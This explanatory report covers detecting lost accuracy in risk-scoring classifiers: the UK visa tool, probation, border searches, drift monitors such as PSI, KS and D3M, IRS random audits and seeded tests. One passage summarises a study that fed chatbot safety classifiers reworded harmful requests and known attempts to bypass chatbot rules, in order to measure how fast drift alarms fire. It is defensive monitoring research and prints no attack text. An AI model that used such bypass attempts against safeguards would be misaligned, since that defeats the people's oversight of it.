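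It is uncertain how far the loop operated in practice. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court in 2020. They argued that it discriminated by race and that the feedback loop made it irrational, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of the council's barristers. Government lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office withdrew it that August, before the hearing, so no court ruled on either argument. Foxglove nevertheless describes the case as a successful judicial review in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*.

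Official reports neither confirm nor refute the loop. Neal, then the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, records it as the claimants' allegation. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by his predecessor (Bolt, 2017), describes regular updates to the tool with data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions after entry. Those breaches are a much better measure of risk than refusals, but still a selective one, because only admitted people can commit them. The Home Office never disclosed the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how much refusals affected the ratings. The best evidence for the loop is that the ministerial authorisation behind the list counted refusals as adverse events.

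Bolt's report warned of a risk that the tool would become a "de facto decision-making tool", but Foxglove also cited the report as stating that it already had. Nearly half of the red visit applications at the Croydon centre in early 2017 resulted in a visa. The immigration law website EIN reports that inspectors who later returned to the subject were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically.

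The loop can occur without automatic refusal, as long as officers refuse some applicants because of their rating whom they would otherwise have admitted. Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a rating and overlook evidence against it. Officers also had little time to resist this bias. In November 2016, the average at Istanbul peaked at 137 decisions per officer per day, or just over three minutes each.

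The checks on officers' work had the same weakness. Managers focused on decisions that went against the rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. An officer who wrongly followed the rating was less likely to be corrected. Mandatory reviews did not cover approved green applications, which were the majority of applications. Reviewers were therefore less likely to examine cases where the tool and the officer could both be wrong.

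### When successful prevention looks like a bad prediction

A decision can also change the outcome instead of hiding it. Suppose a probation office correctly predicts that a man is likely to reoffend, supervises him closely, and he does not reoffend. The record will show a false positive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions that influence what they predict "performative" (*Performative Prediction*, 2020).

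Suppose a tool correctly predicts that, without help, 50% of the 200 people in its high-risk group would reoffend, as would 10% of the 800 people in its low-risk group. The office then supervises only the high-risk group.

| Offending prevented by supervision | Reoffending, high group | Reoffending, low group | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Half | 25% | 10% | 0.61 |
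| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |

If supervision prevents 80% of reoffending in the high group, both groups reoffend at the same rate and the tool seems no better than random. In general, if the true risks in the high and low groups are h and l, and supervision prevents a share e of reoffending in the high group, the observed rate there is h(1 − e). The tool appears useless when e = 1 − l/h, and if e is higher than that, the high group looks safer than the low one.

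A manager might then abandon the tool because of its poor results. But the supervision it guided had reduced the number of people who reoffended from 180 to 100, and some of that benefit would disappear without a way to choose whom to supervise. The office needs to compare supervised people with similar unsupervised people to find out whether the tool is failing or the supervision is working.

Researchers who test PATTERN, the US prison tool, will face this problem once their data include people released after the Bureau of Prisons began using it. They will then have to separate the accuracy of the scores from the effect of the courses and early release that depend on those scores.

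### Searches that find offences where they look

Searches can produce the opposite illusion and make a poor prediction look correct. An agency finds contraband only in the bags it opens, and its database often records every unopened bag as clean. Chang and Wiens study the medical version of this problem, where hospitals record untested patients as healthy. If T is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one, the recorded label is Y × T. When testing does not depend on the true condition beyond what the data already show, the recorded rate is:

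recorded rate = true rate × share tested

Two groups with the same illness rate will seem to have different rates if doctors test one of them more. A model trained on those records will recommend more tests for the group that already gets more. Records of police stops have the same bias. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* notes that stop-and-frisk records reflect whom officers chose to search, and so misrepresent how offending is distributed across racial groups.

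A hypothetical border post has two lanes and enough staff for 1,000 searches a year. In both lanes, 2% of travellers carry contraband. By historical accident, officers search 600 people in lane A and 400 in lane B, and they find 12 smugglers in A and 8 in B. If a model divides next year's searches in proportion to this year's finds, it will again send 60% to lane A. Apart from random variation, the imbalance will persist, and each year's results will seem to justify it.

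A small real difference between the lanes' smuggling rates compounds over time. Each year, the ratio of searches in A to searches in B is multiplied by the ratio of the two smuggling rates. Suppose each lane starts with 500 searches, and 2.2% of travellers in A and 2% in B carry contraband. Lane A will receive about 72% of the searches after 10 years and about 92% after 25, although its travellers are only 10% more likely to be smugglers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result. In its model, police patrol according to the crimes they have previously discovered, and patrols eventually concentrate almost entirely on the area with more crime, even if the difference is slight.

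The border post could detect the problem by dividing finds by searches in each lane. In the example with equal smuggling rates, the result is 2% in both lanes, which shows that lane A deserves no extra attention. This works only if officers choose whom to search in the same way in both lanes. If they search everyone in A but only nervous travellers in B, the two rates describe different groups of people. The comparison also fails when a lane has so few searches that its rate is mostly chance. With 80 searches a year in lane B and a 2% smuggling rate, officers would find nobody in about one year in five, and a model that allocates searches in proportion to finds would then assign that lane none.

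## Can accuracy be estimated before the outcomes are known?

An agency has an applicant's file and the classifier's score soon after the application arrives, but the outcome may take years to appear or never appear. Analysts have therefore looked for ways to estimate a classifier's current accuracy from files and scores alone. Such an estimate is called label-free because it uses no new outcome labels. Every label-free method relies instead on an assumption about how the world has changed.

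### Tests on inputs and scores

The simplest method compares current applicants with a reference group, usually those from the period when the agency last tested the classifier. Banks often do this with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the scores, or the values of one field, into bands and works out the share of cases in each band in the reference period (e) and now (a). The index adds up one term per band:

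PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

A band adds zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another.

| Score band | Reference share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.01 |
| High | 10% | 25% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

Whether a PSI of 0.22 is alarming depends on the threshold used. Solozobov reports that financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, but uses 0.25 for inputs and notes that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rate. Small samples also inflate the PSI. It averages roughly 0.1 with ten bands and 100 applicants, even if nothing has changed.

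The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test avoids bands. For every possible score x, the analyst calculates the share of each group that scored x or lower, written F(x), and finds the largest gap between the groups:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the table, 70% of the reference group and 50% of current applicants are in the low band, so D is at least 0.20. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. With a million in each group, that threshold falls to about 0.002, so an agency with many applicants will find statistically significant changes that are far too small to matter.

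An agency can run either test on the inputs or on the scores. Testing inputs also detects changes in fields that barely affect the score. Testing scores is quicker, but it misses input changes whose effects on the score cancel out. Both approaches assume that a loss of accuracy will change the distribution being tested. People who adapt to screening break this assumption because they try to make their files look like everyone else's.

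### Estimates from the classifier's own probabilities

Confidence-based estimation produces an actual figure for accuracy. It treats each score as a true probability and works in three steps:

1. Add up the scores of the flagged cases. The total is the expected number of true positives, and dividing it by the number of flags gives the estimated precision.
2. Add up the scores of the cases that the classifier did not flag. This is the expected number of missed threats.
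3. Divide the expected true positives by the sum of the two totals to estimate sensitivity.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 cases and scores each at 0.7. The expected number of true positives is 70, so the estimated precision is 70%. If it also scores 900 unflagged cases at 0.02 each, the expected number of missed threats is 18, and the estimated sensitivity is 70 / 88, or about 80%.

This method works only while the scores remain calibrated. If concept drift halves the true rate among the flagged cases to 35%, the estimated precision is still 70%, because it is calculated only from the unchanged scores. The agency would expect 30 false alarms among the 100 flags but would get 65.

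The fictional visa office that flags applicants without a local sponsor is an example of when the method can be trusted. Its classifier estimates a 20% risk for those applicants and a 1% risk for everyone else. In the year before any drift, its precision was 20% and its sensitivity was 69%.

| | Covariate shift | Base-rate shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated precision | 20% | 20% | 20% |
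| True precision | 20% | 67% | 10% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 83% | 83% | 69% |
| True sensitivity | 83% | 69% | 34% |

Both estimates are exactly right under covariate shift, so the office learns that sensitivity has risen before it knows any outcomes. Under concept drift, the estimates are unchanged from the year before, although both true figures have halved.

If the office believes that only the base rate has changed, it can use another calculation. Let r be the share of all applicants that the classifier flags. If sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f are the same as before, then r = s × b + f × (1 − b), where b is the new base rate. Rearranging gives:

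b = (r − f) / (s − f)

The office now flags 20% of applicants. Using last year's true-positive rate of 69% and false-positive rate of 8.2%, the formula gives a base rate of 19.4%. This matches the true base rate in the base-rate column but is far too high in the covariate column, where the office also flags 20% of applicants but the true base rate is 4.8%.

This formula is almost useless when threats are rare. In the system that screens a million applicants, 100 of them threats, the formula gives the right answer only if the false-positive rate stays at exactly 1%. If the rate rises to 1.01%, it estimates about 227 threats instead of 100. The number of false positives also varies by about 100 from year to year by chance, which can cause an error of the same size.

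*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026), a single-author preprint on detecting network attacks, gives an example of both assumptions failing. When the models were tested on traffic from later days, the average gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method tested. The models kept some of their ability to rank attacks above ordinary traffic. But the later traffic included a type of attack missing from the training data, which broke the base-rate formula's assumption that attacks as a class still look the same. Santillana did not test confidence-based estimates of accuracy, but they would have been calculated from those miscalibrated probabilities.

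A visa office's classifier may not meet the calibration assumption even on its first day of use. The office can compare predicted probabilities with outcomes only for people it admitted, so it has checked the high scores least, although they matter most for estimating precision.

### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same past cases tend to agree about familiar files and differ more about unfamiliar ones. A rise in disagreement may therefore mean that the classifier is dealing with cases its training did not prepare it for. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built an alarm on this idea, called D3M. It has three stages:

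1. Developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each case. The average over that range determines the classifier's decision, and random draws from it give alternative decisions.
2. They take many random samples of past cases that they kept out of training. For each sample, they draw many sets of alternative decisions, measure how often each set disagrees with the classifier, and record the highest rate. These records show how much disagreement is normal.
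3. After deployment, they calculate the highest disagreement rate for each new batch in the same way. If it exceeds a chosen percentile of the recorded rates, they raise an alarm.

With the 90th percentile as the threshold, about one batch in ten will trigger an alarm even when nothing has changed. The monitor doesn't need outcomes, and after the second stage it doesn't need the old files either. This would suit an agency that does not want to copy sensitive records to every border post.

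Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models were known to lose accuracy. With batches of 50 cases, it raised an alarm 69% of the time on heart-disease records from different hospitals, 74% on a newly collected set of photographs, and 99% on tissue slides from different hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. An older method called Detectron did better in several of these tests, but it needs the training data and must retrain models during monitoring. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, especially on the heart-disease data, which its developers acknowledge as a shortcoming.

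D3M's handling of harmless drift is more impressive. The researchers trained a model on hospital patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later patients in half-year groups. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the rival methods. When they instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance dropped sharply, and D3M detected the change about as well as its best rivals. This suggests that disagreement can be a better guide to lost accuracy than a change in the data alone.

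The method assumes that the classifier's new mistakes fall on cases where the alternative versions disagree. This assumption fails when someone who poses a threat has learned to look like an ordinary applicant, because every version learned from the same past cases that such files are harmless. Solozobov likewise notes that comparing models cannot detect drift that affects them all in the same way.

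The rarity of threats is again a problem. Suppose that 25 of the 100 threats in the million-applicant system adapt, and that the alternative versions disagree about all 25. If they normally disagree about 1% of applicants, disagreements would rise from 10,000 to 10,025, an increase nobody would notice. D3M also requires a classifier that developers can train the way they train neural networks, so an agency could not use it with a points checklist such as PATTERN.

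### Why more unlabelled data does not help

Some losses of accuracy are invisible to every method that uses only files and scores. The proof compares two possible worlds:

1. The same kinds of people apply in the same proportions in both worlds, so P(X) is the same.
2. P(Y | X) differs. Of the applicants with a certain kind of file, 70% are threats in world A and 35% are threats in world B.
3. The agency has the files but no new outcomes. It calculates scores, flags, PSI values and disagreement rates from the files, so all of these have the same distribution in both worlds.
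4. A test is a rule that turns these data into "alarm" or "no alarm". Since the data have the same distribution, the test raises an alarm equally often in both worlds.

A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time in world A will therefore detect the loss of accuracy in world B only 5% of the time. More applicants would not help, because each extra file is equally likely in both worlds. Past outcomes would not help either, since the two worlds can have the same history until they diverge.

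Solozobov cites Garg and colleagues for the general result that nobody can estimate accuracy on new data without some assumption about how the data has shifted. The methods above are therefore useful only to the extent that an agency has reasons to believe their assumptions. Those reasons have to come from outside the methods, for example from an officer who knows that a new student scheme has opened.

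The proof does not cover signals from outside the file. Complaints and officers' decisions to override the classifier can differ between the two worlds, because an officer who interviews an applicant may learn something that isn't in the file. Solozobov lists such signals as possible monitors but warns that they arrive late and also change with policy or staffing. Overrides are an even weaker signal if officers have a reason to avoid them. In the UK visa offices described earlier, managers focused their checks on decisions that went against the tool's rating.

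### Three drift experiments from 2026

Solozobov's fraud experiment, mentioned earlier, comes from a single-author preprint of April 2026. Solozobov trained a fraud model on the first 30 days of a 182-day set of card transactions, then added artificial drift to the five later 30-day windows, increasing it from one window to the next. The monitor combined PSI on the scores, PSI on 52 inputs and a measure of the model's uncertainty.

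| Artificial change | Windows in which the monitor detected it | F1 in first window | F1 in last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Covariate shift (noise in three inputs) | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Mixed (noise and changed outcomes) | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Changed outcomes, same inputs | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The perfect scores for covariate and mixed drift came from an easy test. The experiment counted a detection when the monitor's reading fell clearly below its reading for the same window without the artificial drift, but a real agency has no such undisturbed copy of each month. The noise was also strong enough for even a crude test to detect. It pushed the PSI for the inputs to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the alarm threshold.

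The complete failure in the last row follows from the proof. That part of the experiment is also an imperfect model of evasion, because it relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate rather than making fraud look legitimate. If the relabelled cases were chosen at random, the model would still have caught about the same share of the remaining fraud, and F1 would have fallen because most of its flags had become wrong. This is closer to a visa office refusing many more harmless people than to one missing more threats.

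The preprint also covers blind periods of 30 to 180 days, in which no new outcomes arrive. It rates the available evidence from 0 to 1, based on how complete, recent, reliable and representative it is. Without drift, the rating is 0.51 after 30 days, 0.42 after 60 and 0.04 after 180. Concept drift lowers the 60-day rating to 0.24. But these figures come from formulas, one of which halves the value of old outcomes about every 35 days. That rate may suit card fraud, but if a vetting agency's latest outcomes were years old, they would count for practically nothing from the start.

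In a May 2026 paper, Lafrance and colleagues simulated a smaller but more realistic kind of concept drift. They started from a survey of technology workers and a model that predicts which of them have sought treatment for a mental health condition. The model relied heavily on whether people said their condition interfered with their work. They then generated artificial respondents for whom that answer predicted treatment less and less well, while the distribution of answers stayed the same. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. A KS test on that answer never detected a significant change, and neither did a monitor that looked for unusual combinations of answers.

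They also tested a monitor that used outcomes and raised an alarm when precision dropped by more than five percentage points. The alarm came at step 6 of 20 when outcomes were available immediately, at step 10 when they were a week late, and never when they were a month or a year late. The run represented only about five weeks, so outcomes a year late could not have arrived before it ended. The test therefore does not show how well such a monitor would work over several years.

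*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied four models that mark messages to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Each run contained 500 harmless messages followed by 300 of another kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the run.

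All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came only after the change, and a matching run without a change raised none. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 messages on average. But the change from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones was a very large rise in the base rate, and Leong says the experiment tests whether changed scores are detected, not whether lost accuracy is.

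The full results also did not support one of the study's early findings. A first round of 200 runs suggested that the pairing of a particular classifier with a particular kind of change explained more of the variation in detection time than either factor alone. In the full 800 runs, the pairing explained 19% of the variation, less than the classifier (25%) or the kind of change (24%). When Leong filled in values for the 106 runs excluded from that analysis, the pairing's share dropped to 2–3%. Detection times still differed between pairings. For example, the test detected reworded requests after 28 messages with one classifier and 86 with another. An agency with several classifiers should therefore set and test an alarm for each.

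In another simulation, more relevant to rare threats, the KS test detected a change 80% of the time only when the new kind of message made up at least 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took more than 900 messages. In the fictional visa system, threats are 0.01% of applicants. Even if all of them changed their files completely, their share would be hundreds of times smaller than the 4% CUSUM needed.

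### Alarms from harmless changes

The experiments also produced many alarms that did not indicate a loss of accuracy. In the first window of Solozobov's covariate test, the monitor detected the noise even though it had not lowered F1. Leong found that the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless messages came from a mixture of sources, including computer code and creative writing, instead of the single source used to set the threshold. A visa office can reduce such alarms by using a reference group that covers a full year and all its main types of applicant.

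Testing many fields at once causes false alarms even when nothing has changed. In a simulation that never altered the inputs, Lafrance and colleagues compared the distributions of 22 inputs at each step and raised an alarm if any differed by more than a fixed amount. They got alarms at 14 of 21 steps, all caused by random sampling. At the conventional 5% significance level, an office that tests 22 independent fields has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm each month it runs the tests.

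The usual correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 22 fields, an alarm for any one field then requires a result that chance would produce only 0.23% of the time. This brings the chance of at least one false alarm back to about 5%, but makes real changes in a single field harder to detect. Ignoring repeated alarms is worse, since staff may then ignore the one caused by a broken data feed.

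### What an agency can still find

These tests work best at detecting broken feeds, because a fault often affects every file at once. Suppose again that the feed of disciplinary reports to PATTERN failed and every prisoner seemed to have a clean record. If the normal share of clean records was 61%, as among people released in 2019, 20 clean records in a row would occur by chance about once in 20,000 times. The Bureau of Prisons could discover the fault within a day, years before any reoffending data arrived.

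The tests can also quickly detect a changed caseload. In the earlier example, where a foreign bank changed the layout of its statements, flags rose from 1,000 to 3,000 among 10,000 applicants, which gives a PSI of 0.27, above both common thresholds. If the office then broke the flags down by bank, it would see that the extra ones all concerned one bank's customers, and it could phone the bank to find out whether the statements were forged.

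Stress tests can help identify the relationships that matter most. Lafrance and colleagues used their simulation to find how far the link between an input and the outcome could weaken before precision dropped below 0.70. For the question about interference with work, the link could weaken by roughly 35%, with a plausible range of 21% to 44%. For four other influential inputs, even a 50% weakening did not push precision below 0.70. An agency could use such results to decide which assumption to check first when it obtains outcomes, but the results depend on a reasonable model of how its data arise.

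The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence about accuracy than an alarm is. When a quarter of the threats in the million-applicant system learn to look harmless, the number of missed threats doubles, but the PSI for the split between flagged and unflagged applicants is only about 0.00000004.

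## How can an agency get outcomes that its own decisions have not filtered?

An agency whose records cover only the people it admitted or searched can get more representative outcome data by fully checking a random sample of cases, regardless of their scores. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run such random audits since the 1960s, with one long gap. They work well for underpaid tax because it is common. Visa and vetting agencies look for something thousands of times rarer, so they need other methods too.

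### The tax agency's random audits

The IRS has scored individual tax returns since 1969 with a formula called the discriminant function, or DIF. A high score means an audit is likely to change the tax owed, and examiners start with the highest-scoring returns. Those audits provide no data on low-scoring returns, so the IRS built its formulas from a separate programme of random audits. Until 1988 it updated the formulas for individuals every three years, according to GAO's *Alternative Strategies to Obtain Compliance Data* (1996).

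The IRS credited the scores with cutting the share of audits that changed nothing from over 46% in 1969 to about 15% in 1992, but this may overstate their effect. GAO's *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999) covered only audits where examiners went through a taxpayer's books in person. Among returns received in 1992, 27% of the score-selected audits changed nothing. The IRS also reported 15% for all district-office audits closed that year, but that total included cases such as people who had filed no return, where an audit seldom ends without a change.

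The next round of random audits was to cover about 153,000 returns for 1994. GAO put the staffing cost at $558 million. The IRS would also have given up $1.45 billion in revenue, because randomly chosen returns take longer to audit and yield less than high-scoring ones. Congress, taxpayer groups and tax preparers objected to the cost and to the burden on honest taxpayers, and in October 1995 the IRS postponed the round indefinitely. IRS officials did not think that ordinary audits could replace the random ones, since examiners had not chosen those returns at random.

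All three attempts to run random audits in the 1990s failed for lack of support, according to Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*. In 2000 the IRS set up a new programme, designed to be less burdensome, which sampled about 46,000 returns for tax year 2001. Examiners first compared each return with the taxpayer's earlier returns and with reports from employers and banks, so that they could accept accurate returns without an audit. This spared fewer people than the IRS had hoped, and 89% of the sample still needed an in-person audit.

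The IRS began using formulas based on the new data in January 2006. For the previous 13 years, it had scored individual returns with formulas based on 1988 returns.

### Did the old formulas get worse?

IRS officials told GAO in 1996 that the scores might become less effective by 1998, as tax law and taxpayers' behaviour changed. The results in GAO's 1999 report end too early to show whether this happened. They cover returns received from 1992 to 1994, and the 1988-based formulas only came into use in January 1993. The share of score-selected audits that changed nothing was 27% for returns received in each of 1992 and 1993, and 25% for 1994.

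Bennett reports that individuals in the 2001 sample had correctly reported 92.4% of the tax they owed, almost the same as the 93.2% in 1988. But the line that examiners corrected most often had changed from interest income to cash gifts to charity. If errors move from one part of the return to another, a formula can lose accuracy even though the total amount of cheating stays the same.

The IRS had a random sample of returns with known results, so it could have tested this directly by scoring those returns with the old formulas and checking how well the formulas ranked them. Bennett does not report such a test. We know that the formulas went 13 years without an update, but not how much less accurate that made them.

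### A dispute about the highest scores

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, later examined a newer set of formulas. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) divided 3,430 audited returns into 11 classes by type and income, and each class into four bands by score. In seven of the 11 classes, the highest-scoring band did not have the highest average tax assessment.

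The IRS objected that the period was too short and the four bands were wrong. TIGTA then repeated the analysis on about 41,000 returns, dividing each class into 20 equal groups. This time the top group did not rank first in nine classes, or in seven after TIGTA limited the effect of extreme results.

| Class | Returns | Average assessment, group 5 | Group 10 | Group 15 | Group 20 (highest scores) | Did group 20 come first? |
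|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,343 | $3,238 | $2,480 | $2,936 | $2,933 | No |
| C | 6,226 | $4,320 | $5,610 | $7,426 | $7,200 | No |
| D | 9,771 | $6,038 | $6,601 | $8,615 | $11,151 | Yes |
| H | 115 | $1,004 | $538 | $710 | $2,307 | No |

In class A, the score seems not to have helped in choosing among the audited returns. But the test is very strict, because it requires the top group to beat 19 others. Class C also fails it, even though assessments there rose by two-thirds between group 5 and group 20. If the scores had ranked returns at random, the top group would have come first in about one class in 20. Class H had fewer than six returns per group, so its averages are mostly chance.

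The IRS pointed out that examiners audit only the top 2–3% of scores, so TIGTA had compared high scores with slightly higher ones. The IRS wanted a comparison with random audits instead. TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020) contains one. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2018, score-selected audits led to an average assessment of $15,185, compared with $5,952 for random audits. Selecting by score does find returns worth auditing, even if the scores rank the highest-scoring returns poorly in some classes.

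The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to study the results further, and said it had already updated the formulas for 10 of the 11 classes. TIGTA replied that the IRS was using its random audits both to build and to validate the formulas. That would be a flaw if it used the same returns for both. Because the IRS now audits a random sample every year, it can build a formula on one year's returns and test it on the next year's.

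### Random audits with poor outcome labels

The IRS uses a different system, the Dependent Database, to choose most audits of people who claim refundable credits, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) found that some of the database's risk scores differed by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

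The IRS judged this system mainly by how few of its audits ended without a change (the no-change rate). But when a taxpayer never replied to its letters, the IRS withheld the refund and recorded a "change". Between 25% and 36% of the system's audits ended this way in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. Suppose that out of 100 people audited, 30 did not reply, 56 had made an error and 14 were right. The official no-change rate would be 14%, but the rate among the 70 people who replied would be 20%.

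IRS officials said that earlier research had not suggested that many of the people who didn't reply were entitled to the credit. Some probably were, though. IRS research also found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A model trained on these results could learn to pick people who don't answer letters. The scoring model that the IRS introduced in 2024 did better on the official measure in its pilot, but a high share of the audits it selected ended by default. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the rate without audits that ended by default.

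Random selection would not have solved this problem, because even a representative sample will have wrong labels if the agency records silence as an error.

### Paying for random audits

The IRS closed between about 14,000 and 23,000 random audits of individuals a year from 2014 to 2018. If it had replaced the 15,553 random audits of fiscal 2018 with score-selected ones, and those had produced as much per audit as the others, assessments would have been about $144 million higher. Forgoing that much is difficult to justify to a legislature, because the benefit of better scores comes later and is hard to measure.

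IRS researchers told TIGTA that tax-law changes and a lack of resources were making the random programme hard to maintain, and that this could degrade the scores. The shortage has since grown. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS had 17,517 employees in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Random audits are an obvious target for cuts because they bring in about 40% as much money per case as score-selected ones.

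### Why random audits fail for rare threats

In the 2001 sample, about 32% of taxpayers had understated what they owed by more than $100, so a random sample of 10,000 returns would contain about 3,200 such understatements. In the fictional visa system, the base rate of true threats is 0.01%, so a random sample of 10,000 applicants would contain one on average. The chance that it would contain none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

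To estimate sensitivity, the agency needs enough true threats to see what share of them the classifier flags. If n is the number of threats in the sample and s is the sensitivity, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

With a sensitivity of 80%, the visa system would need samples of these sizes.

| Aim | True threats needed | Random full checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one threat | 1 | 30,000 |
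| Sensitivity to within 10 percentage points | 62 | 620,000 |
| Sensitivity to within 5.5 points | 200 | 2 million |
| The IRS's minimum for updating a formula | 500 | 5 million |

The last row uses a rule from GAO's 1996 report that each group of tax returns with its own formula must contain at least 500 returns worth auditing. Even if it investigated every applicant, the visa system would need five years of applicants to find 500 threats. The 620,000 checks in the second row would cost about $2.3 billion at $3,700 each, the staffing cost of a planned 1994 tax audit.

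The agency could save money by checking more of the people who score just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match the whole population. This helps if most missed threats score close to the threshold, but it helps much less with people who have learned to look harmless, because their scores are among the lowest.

A full check may also fail to settle the question. A tax examiner can compare a return with records of a year that is already over and still miss some errors, but no investigator can establish what a visa applicant will do in three years.

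Random audits are still a good choice for more common problems, such as forged documents or false benefit claims. The border post described earlier, where 2% of travellers carry contraband, would find about 200 smugglers in 10,000 random searches. If it recorded its classifier's prediction for each traveller, it could estimate sensitivity to within 5.5 percentage points.

### Seeded tests

An agency that cannot find enough real threats can make artificial ones. Airports do this with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. Nobody has to wait for an outcome, because the test's designers already know the right answer.

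Covert tests check more of the system, because an undercover tester carries a real or imitation weapon through the checkpoint and so tests the scanners, pat-downs and staff together. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results in which undercover investigators got banned items past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Although 70 tests is a small sample, the true detection rate in such tests was very likely below about 12%.

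A visa office could insert invented applications with forged bank statements or false employers. If it inserted 200 and caught 160, its estimate of sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Getting the same precision from random audits would take two million full checks.

Seeded tests can also detect a decline quickly. Suppose the office runs 50 tests each quarter and raises an alarm if it catches fewer than 35. With sensitivity at 80%, it would raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If sensitivity fell to 60% for the kinds of threat in the test, the office would have about a 90% chance of noticing in the first full quarter. In the earlier example, an agency that waited for missed threats to surface needed more than three years to have an even chance of noticing.

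These figures assume that the 200 applications are independent tests. If staff produce them from ten templates, and the classifier either catches or misses every copy of a template, the office effectively has only ten tests and its margin is about 25 points. The applications also need to pass through the same forms, data feeds and officers as real ones. If staff type them directly into the model, the test won't detect a broken feed.

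Seeded tests measure detection only of threats that someone thought to imitate. If a quarter of real threats learn to look harmless, as in the earlier example, an office that keeps using its old test cases will still measure a sensitivity of 80% when the true figure is 60%. The office can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for new ways to get past the classifier, using only information an applicant could obtain, and by retiring cases that the classifier always catches. Even a good team may miss a method that real offenders have found.

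The tests also don't measure the base rate or how many harmless people the system flags. A screener who sees an artificial gun every shift may be more alert than one who has not seen a weapon in years, so the measured detection rate may be too high for places that don't run such tests regularly.

### Admitting some people the model would refuse

A visa office could obtain some of the outcomes missing from its records by deliberately admitting a few people it would otherwise refuse. Researchers call this exploration. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, works out how much exploration is worthwhile when each acceptance risks a bad outcome but also gives the decision-maker information.

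In the simplest version of Wei's problem, every case has the same unknown chance of turning out well. The best policy is to accept cases as long as the estimated chance is above a threshold. The threshold starts low, because the first few outcomes are very informative, and rises as outcomes accumulate and each new one adds less information. If there are several kinds of case, the decision-maker applies the same policy to each kind separately.

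This policy assumes that the chance of a good outcome stays the same. Once the decision-maker learns that a kind of case usually turns out badly, it stops accepting such cases and would not notice if the risk later fell. An agency worried about drift would do better to keep admitting a small random share of the cases it would otherwise refuse, indefinitely.

The office whose classifier began to misread one bank's statements could not tell from its records whether it was seeing this fault or a wave of forgery. Admitting a random 5% of the people the classifier would refuse could help it tell the difference.

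| | Normal year | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| People the classifier would refuse | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Admitted at random | 50 | 150 |
| Threats among them, on average | 10 | 11 |
| Harmless people among them, on average | 40 | 139 |

If the classifier were still right about one refusal in five, the office would expect about 30 threats among the 150, so finding only 11 would be strong evidence of a fault. The random choice also gives every refused applicant some chance of admission, so analysts can count each of the 150 people 20 times to estimate the results for all 3,000.

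The drawback is that the office admits 11 threats it would otherwise have stopped. This might be acceptable if "threat" means someone likely to overstay a visa by a month, especially as 139 harmless people get visas they would have been wrongly denied. It is very hard to defend if "threat" means someone planning an attack. In the system that handles a million applicants, admitting 5% of refused people would let in about 500 harmless people and four threats. The agency would learn only that its precision was somewhere between about 0.2% and 2%, and it might wait years for the outcomes.

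The people who might be hurt have not agreed to take part in the experiment, and an officer who has good grounds to refuse someone may have no legal power to admit them for research. An agency can limit the danger by excluding anyone named in specific intelligence, but it then learns nothing about them. It can also interview the others more thoroughly or give them shorter visas, but those precautions may change what people do, so the results would not show how they would have behaved with an ordinary visa.

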